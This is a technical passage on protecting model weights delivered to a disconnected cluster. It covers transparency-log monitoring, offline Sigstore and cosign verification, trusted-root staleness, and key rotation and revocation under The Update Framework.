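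Missing verification was the main failure in the later Ultralytics uploads and would be the main failure in most abandoned-name attacks. It may also explain much of the spread from keyv to other packages, though the published figures don't separate uploads made with stolen npm credentials from those made through compromised workflows. In these attacks, the malicious releases differed visibly from normal ones, but most installation programs didn't check for the difference.

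The operators of the disconnected cluster can guard against both failures by requiring the exact workflow identity and a separate signature from a token held by a member of the developer's staff. A waiting period would also help. One of the experts IT Brew interviewed recommends waiting until a release is at least a week old. Even a day would have left ample time for a warning about TanStack's packages, which outsiders identified within half an hour.

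## Whether anyone reads the logs

A transparency log gives the owner of a stolen identity a chance to notice a malicious release signed with it, but somebody has to check the log. It doesn't stop anyone from signing the release. TanStack's maintainers didn't notice the 84 malicious versions of their packages, which all carried valid signatures in the project's name, until strangers told them. If the operators of the disconnected cluster require a log entry, they rely on somebody at the developer's end to find any entry the developer didn't make and warn them in time.

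### What a monitor does

A *monitor* is a program that reads a log and reports the entries made under a given key or identity. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* presents the project's own monitor, which a developer can run by hand or as an hourly job on GitHub. For the developer of the three-file model, a full round of monitoring would go like this:

1. The monitor fetches the log's latest checkpoint and checks a consistency proof from the checkpoint it saved last time. If the proof fails, somebody has tampered with the log.
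2. It downloads every entry added since then. A careful monitor also recomputes the root from these entries, because the server could otherwise leave one out of its reply.
3. It compares the identity in each certificate with the developer's, for example the address of the release workflow and the login provider that vouched for it. If the developer signs with a long-lived key, it looks for the key's fingerprint instead.
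4. Somebody compares the digest in each matching entry with the list of releases the developer intended to make.

rekor-monitor does the first three steps and reports its matches by email or as an issue on GitHub. It can't do the fourth without being told what the developer meant to release. If an entry matches no intended release, Fotiou and colleagues recommend revoking the key, halting deployment or warning users.

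The list of intended releases has to be somewhere the attacker can't edit, so it can't be kept in the build system. Projects that release automatically often have no such list. In TanStack's case, a maintainer had just merged a fix, so some new signatures were expected, and an alert that the release workflow had signed something would have looked routine. A maintainer would have had to notice that the workflow had signed packages without reaching its publishing step.

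### NVIDIA's search for its own signatures

NVIDIA wanted to find any signature that used its AICR tool's release identity but didn't come from an AICR release. It concluded that it couldn't do this on Rekor v1, which is still the default for most signers.

According to Wadhwa's *Chainguard contributes Rekor Search project to Sigstore*, people can search Rekor v1 through a web page by email address, hash, or an entry's identifier or position in the log. None of these helps NVIDIA. AICR's certificates name a workflow instead of an email address, each signature uses a new key, so there is no fixed key to look up, and NVIDIA can't know a malicious file's digest in advance. The only method left was to read every entry in the log, including other people's.

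NVIDIA measured such a scan and found that it ran roughly 50 times slower than the log grew, so it falls about another 23 and a half hours behind each day.

Rekor v2's static files, called *tiles*, let a monitor download entries in batches of 256 instead of one at a time. NVIDIA puts the improvement at about a hundredfold, enough for a single worker to keep up with signing by all Sigstore users. The two figures imply that the scan runs about twice as fast as the log grows, so a monitor that had been down for a day would need about another day to catch up. The yearly logs also limit how much a new monitor has to read.

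NVIDIA moved AICR's signatures to v2 for this reason, but AICR's verifier still accepts entries from either version because people need to verify older releases. An attacker who controlled the release workflow could record a malicious signature in v1, where NVIDIA can't feasibly look for it, and users would still accept it. Cluster operators can protect themselves by removing the v1 key from their trusted root file, if they no longer need anything signed before the switch.

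Monitoring v1 is easier for a developer with a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Rekor Overview* states that entries can be retrieved by public key, so the developer can run one query instead of scanning the log. But Sigstore calls v1's search index a best-effort service, and if the index omits an entry, the developer may wrongly conclude that no such entry exists. Version 2 has no search function. Sigstore plans a separate one, backed by a verifiable index, to simplify monitoring.

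### Who is reading

According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Purdue University monitors the public Rekor log to check that it remains append-only. This protects everyone against an operator who changes or deletes past entries, but it doesn't help when a thief uses a developer's account, because the thief's entry is added to the log like any other. Only the developer, or someone with the developer's list of releases, can recognise that entry as unauthorised.

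The main tool for that purpose is rekor-monitor. The *Rekor Overview* still describes its identity search as unfinished, but Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) reports work to make it ready for production. The company added support for Rekor v2 and a check that each certificate comes from an authority the user trusts. Without that check, anyone could set up their own authority, issue a certificate in the developer's name and log a signature with it, triggering an alert about a signature no verifier would accept. Red Hat includes the monitor in its product for organisations that run a private log, with consistency checks as often as once a minute.

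Each developer still has to set up a monitor and keep it running. Trail of Bits would like a hosted service where people enter their identity in a web form and receive alerts. Go programmers already have one, GopherWatch, which notifies subscribers when a new version of a module appears.

A hosted monitoring service would require some of the trust that logs were meant to remove, since its operator could choose not to report a particular entry. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) examines this problem for website certificates. It proposes that monitors issue a signed receipt for every certificate they receive, so that a domain owner can later prove that a monitor saw a rogue certificate and ignored it. Owners would also occasionally pose as ordinary clients to test the monitor. The model's developer could run a simpler test by signing a harmless file at an unannounced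 time and checking whether an alert arrives.

Researchers can study the whole log by querying a copy in BigQuery, Google's online database service. In *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*, Blauzvern and Martin-Jones suggest questions such as which build service people use most often to sign. One user has extracted about 8.2 million signed digests from the copy into a 19-megabyte file, the *Sigstore Rekor subject-digest bloom filter*, which anyone can use to test whether a given digest is probably among them. Sigstore still advises software producers to monitor the log directly. A developer who relied on the copy would have to trust Google to keep it complete and current.

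The dataset can't show how many signers monitor their identities, because reading a log leaves no entry in it. Nobody seems to have published a count. The closest evidence is an interview study by Kalu and colleagues, which found "very little mention" of monitoring or witnessing for either of Sigstore's logs. The tools have improved since those interviews, but the participants were security practitioners, and monitoring is probably less common among volunteers who maintain packages in their spare time.

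### Eighteen months of certificates for 1.1.1.1

Automated programs have been reading the web's Certificate Transparency logs for years. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers put new domain names into the logs. Several parties looked up the names within minutes to hours. Some of them also scanned the servers for open ports, which suggested that attackers were using the logs to find targets.

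Even so, a set of improper certificates was in these logs for a year and a half before anyone reported them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates covering 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which uses that address for a public service that translates domain names into network addresses. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that it had entered the address by mistake. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

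Fina revoked nine of the twelve certificates itself, some within minutes, and Cloudflare noticed none of the nine. The other three were still valid when outsiders drew attention to the case, and the oldest had been valid for 102 days by the time Fina revoked it. A post about the case appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its official security channel and misjudged both. Its staff then acted on a message to a public mailing list on 3 September. The same day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed the three valid certificates on a Mozilla security forum.

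Cloudflare was unusually well equipped to catch this because it operates Certificate Transparency logs and runs a monitor that alerts customers to certificates they didn't request. It gave three reasons for missing certificates that it hadn't requested itself. The monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to network addresses rather than names. Cloudflare also had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand, and it hadn't built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its domains.

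The second and third reasons apply directly to software. A laboratory whose workflow signs every test build will produce hundreds of matching entries a week, and people stop reading alerts that are nearly always harmless. The laboratory can avoid this by using a separate workflow for releases and monitoring only that workflow's identity.

Cloudflare also considers the discovery lucky. Most of the programs that connect to 1.1.1.1 don't require proof that a certificate is in a log, so they would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina hadn't logged them.

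### From signature to warning

The time during which a malicious signature can do harm before users learn of it has four parts:

*W* = *L* + *S* + *H* + *V*

Here *L* is the time until the log contains the entry, *S* the time until somebody's scan finds it, *H* the time people take to understand it and decide what to do, and *V* the time until notice to refuse the artefact reaches verifiers. The table compares an invented, well-run project with Cloudflare's timeline for the last of the 1.1.1.1 certificates.

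| Part | Well-run project, hourly scan | Last 1.1.1.1 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| *L*, logging | A few seconds | Assumed to be negligible |
| *S*, discovery | Up to 60 minutes | 5 days 22 hours, until the Hacker News post |
| *H*, human response | 15 minutes | 2 days 7 hours, until Cloudflare notified Fina and Microsoft |
| *V*, verifiers learn | 60 minutes | 9 hours, until Microsoft confirmed it was blocking the certificates |
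| *W*, total | About 2 hours 15 minutes | About 8 days 14 hours |

Logging is the part that cryptographers have worked on hardest, and it accounts for almost none of the total.

The TanStack attacker took six minutes to publish the packages, finishing at 19:26. A monitor running on the hour would have found the entries at 20:00, about ten minutes after a researcher posted a full description of the attack. An hourly scan at a random minute has a one in ten chance of falling within a six-minute release. Scanning every minute would nearly eliminate the scanning delay, *S*, but a maintainer who took 15 minutes to respond would have been too late to stop any of the uploads. An early alert could only have reduced the number of people who installed the packages afterwards.

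Programs that inspect the packages themselves can be faster than an hourly log scan. According to IT-Administrator's *Hunderte npm- und PyPI-Pakete mit Malware infiziert*, the security company Socket's scanner flagged each malicious TanStack version within six minutes of publication. Socket could do this because the packages were public. Nobody outside could scan a model that a thief delivered only to the cluster, so the log entry may be the only public sign of such a delivery.

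The cluster's operators can't make the developer respond faster, but they can protect themselves by waiting longer than *W*. One day would be ample for the well-run project in the table, but not if an alert arrived at 20:00 on a Friday and nobody read it until 08:00 on Monday, which adds 60 hours. The operators should therefore ask the developer whether anyone reads alerts at weekends before they choose a waiting period.

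### Searching the record afterwards

Defenders of logs reply that an entry remains useful even if nobody reads it for months. Suppose the developer discovers in October that somebody copied the private key in March. With only a pinned key, the developer has no list of what the thief signed. The developer can ask every customer for the manifests they accepted, but some will have deleted them. If every verifier required a log entry, the developer can search the log from March to October and find every signature that a verifier could have accepted. Customers can then compare the digests in those entries with what they have installed.

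Sigstore suggests using rekor-monitor in this way, to work out when an attacker first had control of an account. Trail of Bits adds that a malicious release usually leaves other traces, such as build records, but that an attacker can hide them. The 1.1.1.1 case also supports the defenders on this point. By the day after Zhang posted his report, other forum readers searching the logs without Fina's help had found a suspicious certificate for an address assigned to Oracle and several for addresses on private networks.

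Defenders also argue that a permanent public record deters attackers. This is harder to assess, since attacks that never happened can't be counted. The record didn't deter TanStack's attacker, who needed the packages to survive for only a few hours. It should matter more to someone who has stolen a signing key and wants one cluster to run a backdoored model for a year, because a single search of the log during that year could expose the operation. A developer who uses only a pinned key can keep a private list of signatures, but that list won't include any that a thief makes on another computer.

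## Verifying inside an isolated environment

Files reach the disconnected cluster only through a controlled transfer. An operator downloads them on a connected machine, copies them to a disk and loads them into the cluster. The verifier there can't fetch a missing certificate or check whether a key has been revoked, so everything it uses must be transferred with the model or already be in the cluster.

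### What has to cross, and who checks it

Suppose the developer has signed the manifest of the three-file model twice, once with a pinned key and once through Sigstore. The operators need these items on the cluster:

| When | Pinned key | Log proof |
|---|---|---|
| With every release | Model files, manifest, signature | Model files, manifest, bundle |
| Once, by a separate route | Public key, verifier program | Identity policy, verifier program, first trusted root file |
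| From time to time | Newer verifier, replacement key | Newer verifier, newer trusted root file |

The separate route protects the cluster against an attacker who controls the connected machine. If that machine supplied the model, the key and the verifier together, the attacker could replace all three and the cluster would report a valid signature.

The connected machine and the isolated cluster should both run the check. Running it on the connected machine catches a damaged or incomplete download before anyone spends hours copying a hundred gigabytes. The cluster has to repeat it because somebody could alter the files afterwards, on that machine or on the disk. Only the connected machine can look for a newer release, read security notices or search the log for other entries under the developer's identity, so the cluster's operators can't learn about anything that happened after the disk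 left.

Signatures are easy to leave behind if the developer ships the model as a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Sigstore's *cosign*, an introduction to the signing tool of the same name, explains that registries store an image's signature as a separate object, which people can copy but which doesn't automatically move with the image. Red Hat (2025) describes a mirroring tool, then a technology preview, that copies images and their signatures together into a disconnected cluster.

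Dangerzone, a program that makes suspicious documents safe to open by converting them inside a container, combines the two methods (Dangerzone, 2026). Its developers sign each container image with a physical key, record the signature in Rekor and ship the public key with the software. Dangerzone's *Independent Container Updates* (2025) adds a procedure for isolated machines, in which one command creates an archive of the image and the material needed to verify it, and a second loads the archive on the isolated machine.

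### GitHub's offline procedure

GitHub publishes instructions for verifying its attestations without a network. If the developer's workflow has attested the manifest, the commands are as follows, where `$BUNDLE` stands for the file that the first command writes:

```
# connected machine
gh attestation download manifest.txt -R example-lab/example-model
gh attestation trusted-root > trusted_root.jsonl

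# cluster
gh attestation verify manifest.txt -R example-lab/example-model \
    --bundle "$BUNDLE" --custom-trusted-root trusted_root.jsonl
```

The operators copy the model, the manifest, the bundle, the trusted root file and GitHub's command-line program into the isolated environment. The trusted root file covers two services, because GitHub uses the public Sigstore instance for public repositories and its own instance for private ones. For a private repository, the operators should check that the bundle contains a log entry, since a private instance need not publish one. The `-R` option specifies only a repository, so they also need to require the release workflow and the main branch.

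The trusted root file has no built-in expiry date. Suppose the operators generate it on 1 March and don't replace it:

| Date | Event | Result on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | The developer signs version 1.0 | Verifies indefinitely |
| 5 April | The developer signs version 1.1 | Verifies |
| 10 May | The Sigstore service changes its keys | No visible effect |
| 20 May | The developer signs version 1.2 | Fails, although the release is genuine |
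| 1 June | The service revokes one of its old keys | Signatures that depend on the revoked key still verify |

GitHub says key changes typically happen a few times a year and recommends generating a new file whenever new signed material goes into the isolated environment. A new file would fix version 1.2 and bring the cluster up to date on revocations, but only as of the day it was generated. The revoked key is more dangerous than the failed check, because verification still succeeds and nobody is prompted to investigate.

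Each time operators replace the trusted root file, an attacker on the connected machine could substitute one that lists the attacker's own certificate authority and log. A malicious bundle would then pass every check. Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment* has operators copy an archive of the trust material together with a file containing its checksum. Operators can use the checksum to detect a damaged archive, but an attacker who replaces the archive can replace the checksum too.

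A better defence is to check signatures on the trust material inside the isolated environment. Sigstore distributes its trusted root through The Update Framework (TUF), which signs the files it delivers. GitHub's *gh attestation trusted-root* command has documented options for fetching from a custom TUF mirror, starting from a root file that the user has obtained securely by another route. Operators could run such a mirror on the cluster. An attacker on the connected machine would then also need TUF's signing keys to forge the trust material.

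### A repository name that changes hands

When a repository moves, a stranger may be able to register its old name, as the npm flaw disclosed in October 2026 showed. Offline, GitHub's command compares the `-R` value only with the names recorded in the signing certificate at the time of signing, so it can't detect that the repository has since moved or that another repository now uses the name.

Downloading the bundle from GitHub's own service gives some protection, because the service returns attestations only from the repository that currently has the name. A bundle published beside the model has no such filter. For those bundles, GitHub tells users to compare the repository's permanent ID, which survives a rename. An operator looks up the ID on a connected machine, carries it inside and compares it with the ID in the certificate:

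```
# connected machine
gh api repos/example-lab/example-model --jq .id
```

If the command prints 703114822 and the certificate contains 918240075, the attestation came from a different repository. But an operator who first looks up the ID after a takeover will get the stranger's ID, which will match the certificate. Operators should therefore record the ID when they first approve the developer, confirm it with the developer directly, and keep it in the cluster's identity policy. A pinned key avoids the problem because the check doesn't use a repository name.

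### What the cluster loses by skipping the log check

Sigstore's Python client makes no log lookups when it verifies a bundle. In the *Pre-PEP discussion*, its maintainer explained that only an older format, with the signature and certificate in separate files, triggered a lookup by default, and that `--offline` prevented it. The client could still go online to update its trusted root, so the maintainer was changing `--offline` to stop that as well. Cosign 2.0 introduced a similar `--offline` option to stop queries to Rekor when a signature arrives without a bundle. If there is a bundle, Cosign checks it and stops if the check fails. Both clients still require proof of logging when these options are used.

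Chainguard, which supplies container images, gives its customers different advice. Its support article says there is no `--offline` flag and recommends `--insecure-ignore-tlog=true`, which skips the Rekor check. It also recommends `--insecure-ignore-sct=true` if no certificate log is reachable. Cosign 2 does have an `--offline` flag, and the instructions that Debian distributes with version 2.6.2 use it. Using `--insecure-ignore-sct=true` is unnecessary because the certificate contains the certificate log's receipt, and the verifier needs only the log's public key to check it.

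With the Rekor check off, Cosign still verifies the signature, the certificate and the signer's identity, but the cluster no longer requires the signature to be public. An attacker who has taken over the developer's release workflow can get a genuine certificate, sign a malicious manifest and keep the signature out of Rekor, and the cluster will accept it. The developer's monitor then has no Rekor entry to report. Fulcio will have logged the certificate, which could still alert the developer, but that entry doesn't contain the manifest's digest.

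Skipping the certificate log's receipt as well matters mainly if an attacker has compromised Fulcio's signing key, because they could then issue a certificate in the developer's name without recording it anywhere.

Inherited scripts are also worth searching for a third flag, `--private-infrastructure`, which the contributor dylrich proposed for Cosign. It skips the Rekor check in the same way but doesn't print a warning. It suits organisations that deliberately don't use a public log, but in a script for public releases, operators may not notice that the check was skipped.

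### Dating a certificate that has expired

A Fulcio certificate lasts ten minutes, so it will nearly always have expired before the disk reaches the cluster. According to OSV's *GHSA-wfqv-66vq-46rm* (2026), Cosign checks the certificate's expiry against a signed time from Rekor or a timestamp authority, or against the current time if it has neither. With the Rekor check off, Cosign has to use the authority's timestamp or, without one, the cluster's own clock.

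Chainguard's command includes no timestamp option. Going by OSV's description, it should reject any keyless image more than ten minutes old unless the image carries a timestamp that the verifier accepts. Setting the clock back to the day of signing to avoid this error would make Cosign accept anything signed with the image's signing key, including a malicious manifest signed months later by someone who had recovered the discarded key. The better remedy is to carry the complete bundle into the environment and leave the log check on.

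Sigstore describes the usual alternative to trusted timestamps, a certificate that lasts months or years. The developer would have to re-sign the model periodically and verifiers would have to fetch new certificates, which would mean more transfers to the cluster. Minisign can check a signature without a certificate or a clock.

Some verifiers have also had bugs in how they handle time. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Sigstore/Verify package* (2026) describes one in Sigstore's JavaScript library. The library took the signing time from a field in the bundle, but in some bundles no signature covered that field, so an attacker could choose the time. Docker reproduces an advisory about sigstore-go, which accepted a key that was no longer valid at the signed time. A connected computer can receive the fixes automatically, but the cluster keeps the flawed version until somebody carries in a new one.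 An old verifier can also reject good files. Sigstore warns that older versions of Cosign may report a missing timestamp, or no signature at all, when a bundle uses newer features.

The clock also affects rules that compare a date with today's. A slow clock would keep a trusted root file in use past any age limit the operators had set, and a fast one would end a waiting period early.

### Updates that never arrive

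Suppose the developer discovers a serious flaw in version 1.0 and releases version 1.1. The signature on version 1.0 still verifies with the pinned key, and its log proof still verifies because nobody removes entries from the log. If an attacker on the connected machine withholds version 1.1, or an operator forgets to transfer it, neither method alerts the cluster that it exists.

Preventing a return to an older version is easier. Dangerzone saves the log position of the last update it installed and refuses any image with the same or a lower position. For one recent image the position was 929,816,779, and every image signed before it has a lower one. The rule doesn't protect a first installation, which has no saved position. If a developer signs an old image again, that image gets a new, higher position and can pass the check. Rekor v2 starts a new log each year, so a verifier using this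 rule with v2 would have to compare logs as well as positions.

The cluster needs regular information about the current version to detect a withheld update. TUF includes a small signed file, `timestamp.json`, which a repository reissues more often than its other files so that clients can detect an outdated copy. The developer could similarly sign a statement every Monday that names the current version. If the operators carry in each statement and the cluster raises an alarm after ten days without a new one, an attacker can't withhold news of an update for long without triggering the alarm. The operators wouldn't learn from the alarm which release they had missed.

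A script from StellaOps, a small software-security project, sets a package of keys and revocation lists to expire 90 days after creation. GitHub's trusted root file has no such limit, so the operators would have to record its date and enforce a limit themselves.

A regular schedule matters more when a one-way link lets data into the cluster but not out, because the cluster can't request a missing bundle or report a failed check. The sender should therefore verify each batch before sending it, number the batches and send one at the agreed time even if nothing has changed. A missing number then shows that a batch was lost or withheld.

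Warnings take longer to arrive as well. In the timeline for a malicious signature, a well-run project's notice reached verifiers in an hour. If the cluster receives files once a week, a notice can take up to seven days. The developer can also warn the operators by telephone, since they need only the release's name to stop using it. A waiting period works best on the connected side, where the operators can hold the model for a day and check for warnings just before copying it.

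### Checking at the boundary and signing again

Operators can move most of this complexity out of the cluster. A gateway machine with internet access verifies the developer's bundle against a new trusted root file, searches the log and checks for later releases. A staff member then signs the manifest with an internal key, and the cluster pins only that key. Mirantis, which sells a private container registry, documents this kind of signing with Cosign and a self-managed key inside an isolated data centre.

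The cluster can then verify signatures with a small program such as minisign. Changes to Sigstore's keys and file formats affect only the gateway, and one internal key can cover models from many developers. But whoever controls the internal key can make the cluster accept any model, including one that no developer signed. An attacker who controls the gateway doesn't need the key if staff sign whatever the gateway has approved.

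Operators can limit this risk by keeping the internal key on a hardware token, away from the gateway, and by copying the developer's original signature into the environment. If the cluster requires both signatures, an attacker at the boundary can block or delay a model but can't replace it. Staff then have to maintain the developer's key or the trusted root file inside the environment again, but this seems justified for model weights that a cluster will run for months. If the cluster keeps only the internal signature, staff should at least archive the original bundle so that investigators can check it later.

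An import should finish all its checks before it changes anything on the cluster. StellaOps (2025) specifies that its software first checks the signatures on the archive and the manifest, the digest of every file and the log evidence. Only then does it switch to the new data and write an audit record with the archive's digest and the entry's position in the log. A failed import therefore leaves the previous version in use.

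Anyone who can rewrite the identity policy can also get a malicious model accepted. Help Net Security's *Witness* describes a tool that records how software is built and checks the record against a signed policy. Witness can verify across an air gap if the verifier has the policy, the artefact and the matching public key. Its tutorial signs both the build record and the policy with one key, and the article warns that in production, someone who stole that key file could forge both. Similarly, the cluster's operators should not let the gateway sign changes to the identity policy.

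### Running Sigstore inside

An organisation with many internal signers can run its own Sigstore in the isolated environment. *Sigstore in an Isolated Environment* (Petrov, 2026) describes doing this for container images. The setup needed at least Fulcio, Rekor, a certificate log and Trillian, the software beneath the logs. Fulcio also needed an internal login provider. Petrov started these services without major trouble, and most of the difficulty was in delivering the trusted root file to the machines that verify signatures.

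Petrov considered three options for a TUF server. He found the public Sigstore one excessive for a company's internal use. The second created new signing keys whenever it restarted, which would have left verifiers trusting the wrong keys. He chose the third, RSTUF, but it didn't work with Cosign at first. Cosign required a version number in one filename and a digest at the start of other filenames. It also accepted only SHA-256 and SHA-512 digests, while RSTUF's command-line tool always used BLAKE2b.

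Then Kyverno, a program that checks container images before a cluster runs them, couldn't get the keys it needed. It looked for them in separate files, although the trusted root file already contained them, and its older TUF library couldn't handle RSTUF's file layout. Petrov had set Kyverno to block anything it couldn't verify, so the container didn't start. He contributed a change that lets Kyverno read the keys from the trusted root file.

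A private Sigstore shows which internal account or workflow signed a file. It provides no evidence about an outside developer unless somebody at the boundary checked the original signature first. The cluster must also trust the internal login provider, certificate authority, log and TUF server. The same few administrators may run all of these, in which case the log is a weak check on their conduct.

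The identity policy needs as much care here as with the public service. Petrov's example accepts any identity from the internal Git server, so a workflow in any project there could sign an image that the policy accepts. The Cosign flaw that OSV describes, fixed in version 3.0.5, let an expired intermediate certificate pass. It could affect private deployments but not users of the public service. For a cluster that runs one outside developer's model, a single internal key on a token does the same job with far fewer components.

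### Four failures and their remedies

An altered verifier is the hardest failure to detect from inside the environment, because it can report success for any file. Sigstore's *Installation* tells users to check a new copy of Cosign with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography program, and a separate Sigstore key before using Cosign to check anything else. OpenSSL must come from a trusted source, such as the cluster's original operating-system disks.

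| Failure | Effect with a pinned key | Effect with a log proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale root or key | A stolen key still works; releases signed with a new key fail | Revoked service keys still work; releases signed after a key change fail | Carry new trust material with each release and set an age limit |
| Wrong clock | None with minisign | None if the verifier uses a signed time; otherwise an expired certificate may pass | Require a signed time and never set the clock back to make a check pass |
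| Withheld update | The old release still verifies | The old release still verifies | Send numbered batches on a schedule and raise an alarm when one is late |
| Altered verifier | Any file can pass | Any file can pass | Install the verifier by a separate route and check it with a second program |

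## Rotating and revoking keys

Developers who sign releases for years eventually have to replace a key. A planned replacement is called *rotation*. If a key is stolen, they may have to withdraw trust in it early, which is called *revocation*. News of either change reaches the disconnected cluster only in files that operators carry in.

### Replacing a pinned key

Suppose the cluster pins the developer's key 1 and the developer wants to move to key 2. The usual method has an overlap period:

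1. In January the developer generates key 2. The developer then uses key 1 to sign a short statement that contains the new public key and the date on which key 1 retires.
2. From February to July the developer signs every manifest with both keys. Clusters that have installed key 2 check the new signature, and the rest can still check the old one.
3. From August the developer signs only with key 2, and operators stop accepting new releases under key 1.

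The overlap must be longer than the longest gap between transfers to any customer. A cluster that receives files once a quarter could miss a two-month overlap and then reject the next release. Operators also have to keep key 1 to check older models, unless the developer re-signs those models with key 2.

The statement in the first step is only as trustworthy as key 1, because a thief who has copied key 1 can sign a similar statement introducing their own key. Operators should therefore confirm the new key by telephone. OpenBSD ships each key one release early, so users already have the next key if the current one is lost or compromised.

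The developers of Kali Linux, a distribution for security testing, lost access to their repository's signing key in April 2025 and had no replacement ready. They created a new key on 17 April and stopped publishing updates after the 18th, so that nobody would receive an index they couldn't verify. They later warned in a notice that updates would soon fail on nearly every installed system. BornCity's *Kali Linux* (2025) dates the notice to 28 April.

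Kali normally delivers new keys in a package, which each machine verifies with the old key. Without the old key, the developers couldn't sign such a package, so users had to download the new key by hand. The notice included a checksum, which would help only if an attacker had changed the download but not the notice. Some Kali developers had also signed the new key and published their signatures on a keyserver, which was better evidence, but only for users who already had those developers' keys.

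Kali left the old key in its list of accepted keys because nobody had stolen it. Kali says it would have removed a stolen key and published a revocation certificate, a signed notice that a key is no longer valid. If a developer loses the only copy of a key, nobody can make new signatures but the existing ones remain good, whereas a theft puts every signature made with the key in doubt.

Even planned key changes cause trouble for machines that rarely update. The Kali Linux project extends or replaces its key every two or three years and keeps a help page for users whose systems missed the change. In 2018 it let the key expire by accident.

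### Four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) keeps one lost or stolen key from doing this much damage. Work on it began in late 2009, after two of its designers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys and signing threshold.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Where the private keys belong |
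|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and threshold of every role, including root | Offline, with several people |
| Targets | The name, size and digest of each released file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline, or online if releases are frequent |
| Timestamp | The current version number of the snapshot file, and usually its digest | Online, signing automatically |

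For the three-file model, the targets file serves as the developer's manifest. The developer can also use it to delegate some signing authority, for example by letting a medical team's keys sign files in one directory. To end a delegation, the developer signs a new targets file that omits it.

Every file has a version number and an expiry date, and clients reject files that have expired or have a lower version number than the last one. The expiry dates follow a principle in The Update Framework's *Security* that trust should expire if nobody renews it. A client starts with a root file that came with its software. It updates that file, fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order, then checks the model against the digest in the targets file.

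### Replacing one root key out of five

Suppose version 7 of the root file lists keys A, B, C, D and E, held by five of the developer's staff, with a threshold of three. A thief steals E. The staff write version 8, which replaces E with a new key, F, and keeps the threshold at three.

According to The Update Framework's specification, a client accepts version 8 of the root metadata only if it is signed by enough of the keys listed in version 7 and enough of the keys listed in version 8. The same signature can count towards both requirements.

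| Keys that signed version 8 | Valid under version 7 | Valid under version 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | Accepted |
| A, B, F | 2 | 3 | Rejected |
| A, B, E | 3 | 2 | Rejected |

If the thief writes a different version 8 that lists only the thief's own keys, it has only one of the three valid signatures that version 7 requires, the one from E. The old keys' signatures show that the previous holders approved the change, while the new keys' signatures confirm that enough of the new holders can sign, so the staff haven't locked themselves out of the next change. Replacing all five keys at once would take six signatures, three from each set.

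Clients must move through root versions one at a time. If the cluster has version 7 and the current one is version 10, the operators need to carry in versions 8, 9 and 10. Versions 8 and 9 can have expired, because the client checks the expiry date only on the last one. Some clients also limit the number of root changes they will make in one refresh. A client specified by FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, stops after 32.

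This rule also means retired root keys are still dangerous. A cluster at version 7 will accept any version 8 signed with three of the keys A to E, even if the developer retired those keys years ago. Staff should therefore destroy old root keys once they no longer need them, and operators shouldn't leave a cluster several versions behind.

### What a thief can do with each role's keys

The table assumes that the thief has enough keys to meet a role's threshold and also controls what the client downloads.

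| Stolen keys | What the thief can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Keep presenting an old release as the current one | The expiry of the snapshot file |
| Snapshot alone | Nothing, because the timestamp file identifies the genuine snapshot | Not needed |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Also combine lists of files that never belonged together | The expiry of the targets files |
| Targets alone | Sign a malicious list, but not get clients to accept it | Not needed |
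| Targets, snapshot and timestamp | Deliver any file | A new root file, or the expiry of the old one |
| Root | Name new keys for every role, then deliver any file | Users installing a new root file by another route |

The rows for snapshot alone and targets alone hold only if the timestamp and snapshot files contain digests. TUF allows these files to list only version numbers, in which case a thief could substitute a malicious file with the expected number.

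Python's *PEP 458* proposes using TUF on PyPI. Package authors expect their uploads to be available immediately, so one online key would sign the timestamp, the snapshot and the lists of packages. An attacker who broke into PyPI could therefore sign malicious packages. Administrators could replace the online key afterwards because the root keys would stay offline. They would then compare every listed file with the last snapshot they knew to be good and restore any that had changed. To do this, they must have kept copies of old snapshots, or the digests of files, somewhere the attacker couldn't reach.

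A thief can also block updates by signing a timestamp file with a very high version number, such as 999,999. Clients then reject the genuine number 43 because it looks like an older version. TUF calls this a *fast-forward attack*. To recover, the root role replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys. Clients that see the change delete their stored copies of those files and can then accept the genuine numbers again.

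Recovery is possible if one root key out of five is stolen, but there is almost no way to recover if three are. A critic in the forum thread *PEP 458* therefore overstated the problem in objecting that there is no recovery from a stolen root key. TUF's specification warns that if a threshold of root keys is stolen, it is safest to assume attackers have already installed malware on users' machines, and that safe recovery is nearly impossible.

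### Leaving rotation to the service

Under keyless signing, the developer has no long-lived signing key to rotate. Sigstore rotates the keys of its certificate authority, logs and timestamp authority, and distributes the new ones to verifiers through TUF, so one change serves every developer who uses Sigstore. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes gathering the root keys from around the world to sign a new set of everyday keys.

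The developer's identity will still change if the developer renames the release workflow or moves to another code-hosting company. The cluster will then reject the next release until somebody updates its identity policy. TUF doesn't deliver that update, so the operators need to confirm it with the developer, much as they would a new pinned key.

An organisation that runs its own Sigstore also has to handle key rotation for the service. Petrov (2026) set up a private TUF repository because he expected keys and service addresses to change and didn't want to copy files to every environment by hand. His verifiers need only the trusted root file, but his signers also need a file listing the services' addresses. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Rotate your certificates and keys*, administrators of its Sigstore product must install a separate TUF tool and look up the active log's identifier.

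### How often Sigstore replaces its logs

Rekor v1 has one public address, and Sigstore can start new logs behind it. Red Hat's *Sharding for Security and Scalability* (2022) explains that this ability, added in version 0.6, made it possible to replace the log's signing key. In Rekor v2 every log has its own address, such as log2025-1.rekor.sigstore.dev, and Sigstore freezes the old log shortly after opening a new one.

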